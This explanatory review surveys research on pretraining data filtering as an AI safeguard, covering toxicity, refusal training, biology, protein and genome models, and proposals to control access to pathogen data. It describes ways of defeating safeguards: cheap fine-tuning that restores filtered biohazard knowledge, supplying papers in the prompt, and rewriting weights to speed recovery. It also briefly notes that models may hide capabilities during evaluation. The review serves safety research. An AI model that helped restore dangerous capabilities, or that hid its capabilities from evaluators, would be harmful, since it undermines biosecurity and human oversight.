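The main evidence that filtering can weaken a developer's control comes from experiments with toxic text, such as slurs and other abuse. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that removing toxic text from pretraining data makes a model produce less of it but also makes the model worse at identifying it. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of such data choices but did not eliminate them.

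In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic training data could make a model easier to correct afterwards. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The posts made up 0 to 25 percent of the data. Models trained on more 4chan posts were better at recognising toxic text.

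Their explanation concerns the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of these directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i

Here v(i) and v(j) are vectors of length one that point in the directions of the two concepts. An entanglement of 0 means a concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means it shares a direction with another concept or points exactly opposite to it. In a toy network, a pattern rare in the training data was highly entangled, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity is entangled with harmless concepts, pushing a model away from toxicity will disturb those concepts too.

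Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the larger models less toxic. Steering shifts the activity of selected parts of the network away from the toxic direction while the model writes. Preference training trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' output on one set of prompts.

| Method | No 4chan data | 10% 4chan data |
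|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained without them. After weak steering, it was less than half as toxic as the other model, and the two were about equally good at predicting ordinary text. But its advantage was small with supervised fine-tuning, and steering worked less well when 4chan posts made up more than 10 percent of the data.

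The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5 percent of the time against the model that had seen 4chan and 46 percent against the one that had not. The test used only 200 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance.

O'Brien and colleagues found a similar weakness in a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text. Prompts containing examples of harmful answers worked much better on it than on an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this problem affects only propensities, such as abusiveness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. Scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, so removing that part can leave a model unable to supply them.

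A model's poorly controlled harmful tendencies often hurt people who don't use the model. If a developer filters abusive content out of the training data and then has more trouble suppressing the abuse the model still produces, the groups targeted by that abuse suffer most. Moderators who use such a model to detect abuse would also miss more of it.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether removing knowledge causes the same problem. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer general requests normally. They repeated this training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

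The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did worst, because it refused general requests almost as often as health questions. It did better when the models learned to refuse with a single token instead of a sentence.

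Rathi and Radford argue that recognising toxicity differs from recognising medical content. A model trained on clean text has still seen most of the words that appear in abuse, but in other contexts, so it has to judge how a writer is using them, whereas a model trained without medical tokens can learn to refuse when it meets words it has hardly seen. This may also explain the trouble with document filtering, which leaves many medical words scattered through other documents, though the paper does not test that explanation.

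If the model is only separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones, it should have trouble telling one unfamiliar subject from another. Rathi and Radford tested this by having 61-million-parameter models distinguish neurology text from infectious disease text. Models trained with token filtering did much worse than the unfiltered model, although they could still distinguish both subjects from non-medical text. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine while answering those about another.

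Dual-use science requires distinguishing hazardous knowledge from closely related harmless knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) studied this distinction in models whose training data had not been filtered for weapons content. A 14-billion-parameter model trained to refuse hazardous biology questions also refused 97 of the 166 virology questions in MMLU. Refusal training can therefore make related knowledge unavailable even when the model still has it.

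They got better results by teaching the model the hazardous answers as well. During further pretraining, they put a special marker before hazardous sentences. They then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. Without the marker, this model refused only 33 of the virology questions. Its accuracy on WMDP biology questions fell from 79.2 percent before the training to 17.9 percent after it. The method suits only closed models, because their provider can keep control of the marker.

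Lee and colleagues think that a model refuses more selectively when it can base the refusal on the answer it would otherwise give. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30 to 100 percent. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.54 out of a possible 1, so other factors mattered too. The experiment also included no models that had never learned the subject, and these may behave differently from models that learned wrong answers.

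These findings fit with Rathi and Radford's. A filtered model can learn to refuse a whole field, but it probably needs some knowledge of the field to tell a dangerous question from a harmless one. An ordinary user, such as a student with a harmless question about a virus, may therefore get a refusal or, if the developer hasn't trained the model to refuse, a confident wrong answer like the one that gave social media as the cause of botulism.

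## How hard is it to restore the missing capability?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on the material its developer filtered out. Filtered language models have resisted fine-tuning for longer than models with other safeguards, but in the best-known test the computing power needed to undo the filtering cost less than $100. Users can also supply the material without changing the model, by putting it in the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. Filtering does little to stop a model from using information in its prompt.

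### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps, so the time needed to restore a capability depends on how far the weights are from ones that would provide it. Refusal training and unlearning leave most of the knowledge in the network, and a small change to the weights can let it affect the output again. A model that never learned a fact has to learn it from the fine-tuning data.

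To test whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights, researchers make the model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and then ask about the others. The retraining data does not contain those other facts, so a model that gets them right must still have had them in its weights. According to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), no unlearning method tested came close to halving a model's accuracy on the other facts after retraining. An attacker may therefore need only a few examples from a subject to restore an unlearned model's knowledge of it, but needs text covering everything they want a filtered model to know.

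The difference is one of degree, because a filtered model has still learned general biology, and probably some of the filtered subject from documents the filter missed. It therefore learns the rest faster than an untrained network would.

To measure resistance, researchers usually fine-tune the filtered model until it does as well on the filtered subject as an otherwise identical unfiltered model. If L(t) is the filtered model's loss after t tokens of fine-tuning and L₀ is the unfiltered model's loss, the recovery cost is

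T = the smallest t for which L(t) ≤ L₀

They can use a test score in place of the loss, and the choice turns out to matter a great deal.

### The test with 305 million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on two passes through the WMDP makers' proxy papers. This came to 305 million tokens and a little over 10,000 steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. In ten earlier papers, attempts to draw dual-use biology out of language models stopped after 8 to 3,000 steps. O'Brien's data was also close to ideal for an attacker, because the WMDP exam questions came from the same kind of papers.

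The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing post-training safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard, but did not change the filtered models' scores on weapons-related biology.

This does not mean the knowledge was still missing after 10,000 steps. In a blog post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant if the model's WMDP score stays below the unfiltered model's after the fine-tuning. By that standard, the model with the strong filter failed on at least one test before the run ended. EleutherAI, which led the project, released a fine-tuned copy of that model called *deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-adversarial*. According to its model card, after 6,500 of about 10,600 steps, or roughly 187 million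 tokens, its score on the robust set of multiple-choice questions had risen from 34.6 to 43.4 percent, compared with 43.0 percent for the unfiltered model. The fine-tuning also lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 44.3 to 42.7 percent.

EleutherAI picked the checkpoint with the highest score, which slightly overstates the attack's effect, but chance cannot explain a rise of nearly nine points on 868 questions. Some of the rise may come from familiarity with the language of biology, which had raised scores in an earlier experiment even when the facts in the text were false. The model card gives no score for the cloze test, on which the filtered model had done no better than guessing, and the model may have recovered less of the knowledge needed for that test.

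### What restoring the knowledge costs

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a team that includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated the cost of such a run. O'Brien and colleagues' four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The team estimates that one run adjusting all the weights takes close to 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour, and concludes that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. It found similarly low costs for protein models.

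Pretraining one of these models took about 15,600 processor-hours, and the attack used less than a tenth of a percent of that. At the same prices, a safeguard that fails after 300 steps costs about $1.40 to undo. The tenfold improvement therefore raises the cost of an attack from a dollar or two to a few tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a person with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at very little extra cost.

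Restoring the capability would cost more in a larger model. The 187 million tokens were about 0.034 percent of the pretraining data. If the same share were enough for a model that cost $100 million to train, the computing would cost about $34,000, which an organised group could afford. Nobody has published a test at that scale, and the studies disagree on whether the share needed rises or falls as models grow.

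All these figures assume that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that a good fine-tuning set might require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. That estimate may be too high for the proxy papers, since they came from PubMed, a public database, and part of the $200,000 went to exam questions an attacker would not need. The estimate may be too low for real weapons knowledge, because the material is harder to find and a novice, the kind of user developers worry about most, could not easily tell which documents are useful. An expert who could tell might not need the model much. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relation between the effort put into a dataset and the effect of fine-tuning on it is poorly understood.

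The knowledge also has to be restored only once, because whoever restores it can publish the new weights, as people already do with models whose refusals they have trained out. EleutherAI's restored model is available for download, which is reasonable because it contains only proxy knowledge. With real weapons knowledge, the filter would have to make restoration hard enough to deter even the most capable person willing to share the result, because a novice could download that person's model.

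"Tamper-resistant" therefore means only that restoring the capability takes more fine-tuning than it would with other safeguards. That amount may still be small for a determined attacker. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish this from "tamper-robustness" and say they do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

### Filtering compared with unlearning

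Rathi and Radford made a similar comparison in medicine. They fine-tuned models on medical papers and counted the tokens each needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting such papers. As a baseline, they took an unfiltered model and applied an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal activity on medical text toward a random pattern.

| Safeguard in the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Tokens needed to recover, relative to unlearning |
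|---|---|
| Unlearning | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Token removal lasted much longer than unlearning here, but document filtering, the kind of filtering O'Brien and colleagues used, lasted only one and a half times as long.

Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model was much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models. Its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. A developer who compared the models only before fine-tuning would have picked the safeguard that was easiest to undo.

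With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to regain the missing capability. This relative amount fell faster for unlearning than for filtering, so Rathi and Radford expect filtering's advantage to grow with scale.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also found that filtering held up better against fine-tuning in larger models. They trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters without text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each missing subject. They recognise that the test itself produces part of the trend, because half a million tokens is a smaller share of a larger model's training. In a separate experiment with 800 million parameters, the same kind of fine-tuning mostly reversed an unlearning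 method. They describe their test as modelling a limited adversary, and expect that an attacker with much more data could restore at least some of the missing capability in filtered models.

These results are compatible with Rathi and Radford's, because a larger filtered model may need more text to recover the missing capability, but less as a fraction of the amount it was pretrained on.

### Why 0.1 million tokens undid a filter

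Glarou and Jaggi's result was much less encouraging. Their document-filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters caught up with the unfiltered one after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, which is roughly 75,000 words, or perhaps fifteen papers. O'Brien and colleagues' model needed nearly 1,900 times as many tokens.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered subject | Biology related to weapons | Medicine |
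| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.03 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | About 21 billion |
| Data removed | 8–9% of documents | 20% of tokens |
| Measure of recovery | Multiple-choice exam | Loss on medical papers |
| Tokens needed to recover | About 187 million | About 0.10 million |
| Share of pretraining | 0.034% | 0.0005% |

Differences in the length of pretraining explain part of the gap, which shrinks from about 1,900-fold to about 70-fold when measured as a share of pretraining.

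How recovery was measured probably explains much of the rest. Loss on medical papers depends on every word in them, including stock phrases, the way statistics are reported and the order of the sections. Glarou and Jaggi had pretrained their models on educational web pages, which are written differently. A small amount of fine-tuning can therefore lower a model's loss by teaching it the style of medical papers, before it has learned much medicine. The unfiltered model that set the target had no such fine-tuning. Learning the style helps less with an exam question about a particular mutation, which requires a specific fact. Fifteen papers contain only a tiny fraction of medical knowledge, so the fine-tuned model probably hadn't learned everything the filter removed. Roland and colleagues reduced this problem by including general scientific papers in every model's pretraining, so that all the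 models were already trained on the format.

How hard a capability is to restore also depends on the subject. A document filter leaves in medical passages from documents on other subjects, so the filtered model may already have known a fair amount of medicine and had little left to learn. If so, removing a larger share of the data did not make the filter more durable, because medicine is such a broad subject that much of it remained.

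The effect of model size is harder to judge. Restoring the capability in Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models took 0.13 million tokens of fine-tuning at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at 1.03 billion, so larger models were no harder to restore within that range. It is unknown whether this holds at 6.9 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi chose the fine-tuning schedule that worked fastest on each model, which lowers the token counts. O'Brien and colleagues concede that better attacks than theirs probably exist.

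The other safeguards in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model also took little training to undo. Unlearning applied on top of document filtering raised the number of tokens needed to restore the capability to 0.15 million, and token filtering raised it to 0.23 million. Their own method, which also trains the model against medical text during pretraining, raised it to 2.09 million, still only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

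Neither 0.1 million nor 187 million tokens is a general estimate of how much training it takes to undo a filter. A developer would have to fine-tune its own model and test it on the tasks it is worried about, since a model can regain fluency in a subject long before it can use that knowledge to do anything useful.

### Does missing information guarantee slow learning?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenge the idea that missing knowledge is what slows the attacker down. Two networks with different weights can give the same output for every input. But fine-tuning may be faster for one than for the other, because the same small update to the weights changes their behaviour by different amounts.

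Rosati and colleagues tested the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. In a short fine-tuning test on WMDP questions, the filtered model at first learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. When the researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form, it learned the training questions about as well as the unfiltered model in the same number of steps. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights could make it learn more slowly than the filtered one. The rewriting added no knowledge and took almost no computing power. The researchers conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance after accounting for the form of the weights.

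They also prove that the amount of information a model holds about a subject cannot, by itself, guarantee that teaching it the subject will take a minimum number of fine-tuning steps. Their counterexample is a simple model that holds no information about the task and still learns it in one step.

The proof shows that filtering can't be guaranteed to slow every attack, but it could still slow most attacks on real models. The experiment casts more doubt on O'Brien and colleagues' results, though it trained the models for about 300 steps rather than 10,000, and on exam questions rather than scientific papers. On questions kept out of the training, the rewritten filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one at the end, but three runs are too few to tell whether that difference was real. An attacker can choose whichever form of the model learns fastest, so until someone repeats the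 longer test on rewritten models, the 187 million tokens are best read as the amount one attack needed.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues found, in a test with 1,000 questions about biology papers, that a filtered model can still use an abstract supplied in the prompt. Many AI products now include a search tool that can fetch such text.

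However, the test was easy. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer given the abstract, so a good score shows only that the model can find a stated answer in a short passage. Someone planning a weapon would have to find the right papers, combine them and notice what they leave out. The experiment did not test these skills, and a model with no background in the subject might be bad at them.

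Circuit breaking can block this route, at least until someone alters the model. It works on the internal activity that a text produces as it passes through the network, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. Call that list h before the training and h′ after it. For harmless text, the training keeps h′ close to h. For text on the forbidden subject, it pushes the two toward a right angle, so that

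h · h′ ≈ 0

The later layers then receive a signal unlike the one they learned to use, and the model can no longer process the text properly. This happens whether the information comes from the model's weights or from a paper pasted into the prompt. Models with circuit breaking had trouble answering the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. They would presumably also have trouble summarizing a virology paper that a doctor pasted in.

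Filtering and circuit breaking have different weaknesses. Filtering did better against automatically generated attack prompts, and circuit breaking did better when the prompt contained sample questions with their answers. Circuit breaking wears off under ordinary fine-tuning, while filtering doesn't. When O'Brien and colleagues combined the two, the models were better than those with filtering alone at resisting prompts with sample questions and attacks that interfere directly with a model's internal activity. They did about as well on the other tests.

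But no model, whatever its safeguards, withstood being fine-tuned and then given the relevant paper's abstract along with the questions. This is probably because fine-tuning wears away the circuit breaking, and the prompt then supplies the facts that the filter removed. The attack also weakens the argument that data is the bottleneck, because an attacker who can look up the relevant paper does not have to teach the model the whole subject first.

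### Closed and open models

An attacker can combine the two routes only with access to the weights. If the model is closed, the provider decides who may fine-tune it and on what data, and users cannot remove circuit breaking. The provider can also screen what the search tool returns. Filtering is then mainly a backup in case other safeguards fail. For example, a user who gets past a filtered model's classifiers can extract less knowledge from it, and anyone who steals the weights must do some extra work to restore the missing capability.

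Fine-tuning tests can also help the developer of a closed model argue that it is safe. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is weak evidence, because the model may be hiding or suppressing the capability. If the developer's own staff cannot elicit it with extensive fine-tuning, the model is more likely to lack it. That result could support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. For this purpose, the test needs to reveal the capabilities the model already has, regardless of what an attacker could teach it later.

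For an open-weight model, the attacker has both routes, can try as often as they like, and can wait for better methods and cheaper processors. Filtering and circuit breaking still stop people who would ask the model a dangerous question but would never fine-tune it, and such people may account for most of the potential misuse. They offer much less protection against a group that can hire one competent engineer and obtain the right papers, so a developer worried about such a group can't rely on filtering alone when deciding whether to release the weights.

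## Does filtering work for protein and genome models?

Developers of biological AI models often publish the weights, and some leave dangerous viruses out of the training data as a precaution. In the best controlled test so far, leaving them out made protein models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins and hardly affected their other abilities. But even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing.

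### What the models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 standard amino acids. A genome is a much longer string with only four letters, one for each kind of nucleotide. A model can learn from these strings much as a language model learns from text. The ESM protein models learn by filling in hidden amino acids, and Evo 2, a genome model from the non-profit Arc Institute, learns by predicting the next nucleotide.

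A model that does this well has learned a lot about which changes a protein or gene can tolerate. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), Evo 2 trained on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides and could tell harmless mutations in a breast cancer gene from potentially harmful ones with more than 90 percent accuracy. Such models can also write new sequences. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a progress report from a year later, describes a test of 285 designs for bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria), of which 16 worked.

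Someone could apply the same abilities to a virus that infects people. A protein model doesn't converse with users, so it can't refuse a request, and users can remove separate filters, as they can with open language models. Leaving out data is also simpler than with web text, because public sequence databases usually name each sequence's source organism. A developer can therefore select the viruses by label, without a classifier.

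Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of bacteriophages. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports that the company removed viral data from the training set of its open ESM3 model, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes data exclusion as the default safeguard for models of this kind.

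Excluding viral data from training makes a model a worse starting point for public health work such as identifying dangerous virus variants. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an ESM model on coronavirus proteins and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them.

### Training ESM-2 with and without viruses

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which compares models trained on filtered data with models of the same design trained on unfiltered data. The researchers trained 23 versions of ESM-2, an open protein model, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens (one token is one amino acid). The full dataset had 49.5 million protein sequences. Each of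 the four filters removed everything that the narrower ones did.

| What the filter removed | Share of sequences removed |
|---|---|
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.8% |
| All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

The team used all four filters at every size except the largest, where it used only the two broadest.

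The models then took three tests. One measured their loss when they guessed a hidden amino acid. Another asked which distant parts of a protein chain touch each other once the chain has folded. The third concerned mutations. When a mutation replaces one amino acid with another, the model's score for the change is

score = log p(new) − log p(original)

where p is the probability the model gives to each amino acid when that position is hidden. A low score means that the change looks unnatural to the model, so it probably damages the protein. The researchers compared these scores with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the same order as the laboratory did and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

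The table shows how the filter that removed all viral proteins changed the results on viral proteins.

| Parameters | Change in loss | Change in correlation with measured mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

The changes in loss are statistically clear at every size, but the changes in correlation are clear only for the two largest models. The filter also lowered the share of correct contact predictions by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in the three largest models.

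A fall of 0.124 is large compared with the gain from increasing model size. Between the smallest and the largest model, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it, so the filtered models got about 36 percent of the improvement (uncertainty range 13 to 60 percent). On non-viral proteins, they got 99 percent. Their loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered models' at every size, and the two largest got slightly better at predicting contacts in those proteins.

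The gap widened with size because, as in language models, the unfiltered models improved faster. The researchers trained each model only once, and for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2, so the exact trend is uncertain. The damage to viral predictions was still growing when training stopped, which suggests a longer run would have shown a larger effect.

### One virus family and most of the loss

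Most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the largest model, they accounted for about 77 percent of the total rise in loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. In the six mutation experiments on retroviruses, the correlation fell by 0.342 on average, compared with 0.018 in nine experiments on the family that includes influenza. No family other than retroviruses showed a statistically clear drop. The average fall across all 31 experiments was 0.124, but without the six on retroviruses it would have been about 0.07.

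The unfiltered models were better at retroviruses than at any other family, so filtering could reduce their performance most there. The same pattern held across families in the two largest models. ESM-2 is also weaker on viral proteins than other protein models are. The tiny effect on influenza may therefore mean that the unfiltered model had learned little about influenza for filtering to remove.

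Still, the filter had less effect on the viruses governments worry about most. At 650 million parameters, loss rose by 0.361 on human-infecting viruses that are not on official biosecurity control lists, but by only 0.070 on viruses that are on those lists and 0.008 on influenza A. A developer who reported only the average would hide this difference.

The narrowest filter removed about one sequence in 900, yet at 650 million parameters it had nearly two thirds of the effect of the broadest, which removed 42 times as many. The broad filter becomes more valuable as models grow. Also removing similar non-viral proteins made no measurable difference in the smallest model but increased the effect by about half in the largest. Larger models apparently learn something about viral proteins from similar proteins in other organisms, which a filter based only on the virus label leaves in.

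### The price of undoing the filter

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the withheld proteins, until they predicted viral proteins as well as unfiltered models of the same size. Models of every size caught up on average performance. The costs below are for catching up on amino acid prediction, at the team's price of $4 per hour for one Nvidia H100 processor. They are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals.

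| Parameters | Cost of catching up |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 |

Catching up on predicting the effects of mutations cost less, about $16 to $23 for the largest model. Training a filtered model only on laboratory data about non-viral proteins also restored some of this ability, although an unfiltered model gained more from the same training.

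Larger models learned more from each step of the extra training, but they had a wider gap to close, so they needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, up to 0.4 percent. Rathi and Radford had found that this share shrank as language models grew. The researchers think the cost of recovery could become a real obstacle for much larger models. That may not happen soon, because biological models tend to be much smaller than leading chatbots, and one that cost a hundred times as much to restore would still take less than $8,000 of computing.

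The ESM-2 results support one argument for open release, that a filtered model gives the public a useful tool without the dangerous capabilities, but only for people who use the model unmodified. Anyone who has the viral data and can train a small model can make the filtered model perform about as well as the unfiltered one. When deciding whether to publish the weights, a developer should therefore assume that the filtered model poses the same risk from these people as the unfiltered one would.

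Getting the data is also less of an obstacle than it is with language models. Most of the relevant protein data is already in public databases, and anyone can find the viral sequences using the same labels developers use. For this reason, the team left the cost of finding and preparing data out of its estimates. It also tested only one kind of attack, and says cheaper ones may exist.

These experiments measured skill with viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how a change in loss or correlation translates into an ability to cause harm. A person with a restored model would still have to make and test whatever it suggested. Training a model to restore its capabilities also takes some expertise, though that may soon change. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general-purpose AI systems may help users restore capabilities that developers filtered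 out. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that leaving out data slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

### Evo 2 and its missing twin

Two teams have tested whether fine-tuning can restore what Evo 2's developers left out. Both used the 7-billion-parameter version, which is more than twice the size of the largest ESM-2 model in the British study.

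Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely options for each prediction. There are four nucleotides, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's median perplexity on the test viruses was 3.83 before fine-tuning, hardly better than guessing, and 3.55 afterwards. A control version fine-tuned on bacteriophages reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant.

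The researchers also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the Covid virus escape antibodies, although its training data had not included that virus. Given one mutation that helps and one that doesn't, the fine-tuned model ranked them correctly 59 percent of the time. The original Evo 2 did no better than chance, and a tool built for this task scored 80 percent. The researchers had to shorten the stretch of genome the model could process at once, so these results may understate what fine-tuning can restore.

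Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that Evo 2 quickly learned to predict the sequences of a virus after fine-tuning on its close relatives. Fine-tuning on more distant relatives helped much less, and in one case not at all. They also found some information about the effects of viral mutations in the model's internal activity before any fine-tuning, so the data exclusion had not removed all such information. They stress that the correlations were modest and do not show that Evo 2 is a real-world threat.

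Neither team had a version of Evo 2 trained with the excluded viruses, so they could not tell how much ability the exclusion had removed or what share of it fine-tuning restored. For example, fine-tuning restored nearly all of the loss if an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 60 percent on the antibody test, but less than a third if it would have scored 80 percent. Wei and colleagues used ESM-2 for comparison, but it is a protein model with a different design and different training data, and it is weak on viruses.

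Both teams also focused on prediction. Arc Institute says that when its testers had Evo 2 generate proteins of dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". Neither team tested whether fine-tuning changes that.

### Controlling access to the data

If adding the missing data back restores a model's abilities, governments could try to control that data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will continue to need large datasets, and the ESM-2 results give this approach some support. Removing only some virus families from the training data reduced performance mainly on those families, so the models seem to need data on a family to perform well on it.

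*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, which sorts biological data into five levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
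| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive and avoid detection | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0. To use data from the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computing system to which they send their code instead of downloading the data. Staff would check the results before releasing them, and the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside the system. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Bloomfield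 and colleagues also want deadlines for decisions, a right of appeal, and no restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak.

Their scheme covers only new data, so the sequences that restored the ESM-2 models' abilities would remain public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous abilities depend on laboratory measurements of what viruses and their mutations do, which are expensive to produce and which governments could still control. They admit that some models can predict from sequences alone how well a virus will function. The ESM-2 study gives another reason to doubt the assumption, because its filtered models regained their ability to predict mutation effects after training only on sequences. New measurements might still allow much better predictions than these models made, in which case controlling them would be worthwhile.

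Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some companies make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes a managed access system for American biological data more broadly, partly to make scattered and incompatible datasets easier for legitimate researchers to use.

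Others would control access to the models instead. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a report by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for the biosecurity group NTI|bio, which proposes restricting access to each biological AI tool according to its risk. This could protect a model even when the data needed to restore its dangerous capabilities is public, but only if its developer does not publish the weights.

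## Which dangerous capabilities can filtering not remove?

Filters and controls on data access are both based on the assumption that a dangerous capability depends on particular data, which someone can identify and withhold. This is reasonable for facts about a family of viruses, but less so for hacking, which a model can largely learn from ordinary programming data, or for a conclusion that a capable model can work out for itself.

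### Facts and general skills

Marosi and Antal's chess experiments suggest testing the assumption by training a model without any examples of a skill. If the model does little better than guessing, the skill depends on its own data and a filter can remove it. If it does nearly as well as a fully trained model, the rest of the data teaches most of the skill. For example, a model trained without papers on a certain flu mutation has little basis for saying what the mutation does, but a model asked why a program crashes can use everything it has learned about programs.

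According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) draws a slightly different distinction, between complex harmful behaviours, such as helping to develop weapons, and simple ones, such as writing offensive text. The difference matters for hacking, which is complex but does not depend on a separate body of facts.

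There is little evidence for either contrast. For the narrower behaviours, Bengio and colleagues cite the experiments with 4chan posts and Wei and colleagues' tests of Evo 2. Evo 2 had no unfiltered version for comparison. The later ESM-2 experiments suggest that a narrow filter can work, at least in protein models. A filter's success probably depends more on whether a model can learn the same thing from the remaining data than on how narrow the subject is.

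### Offensive and defensive cybersecurity

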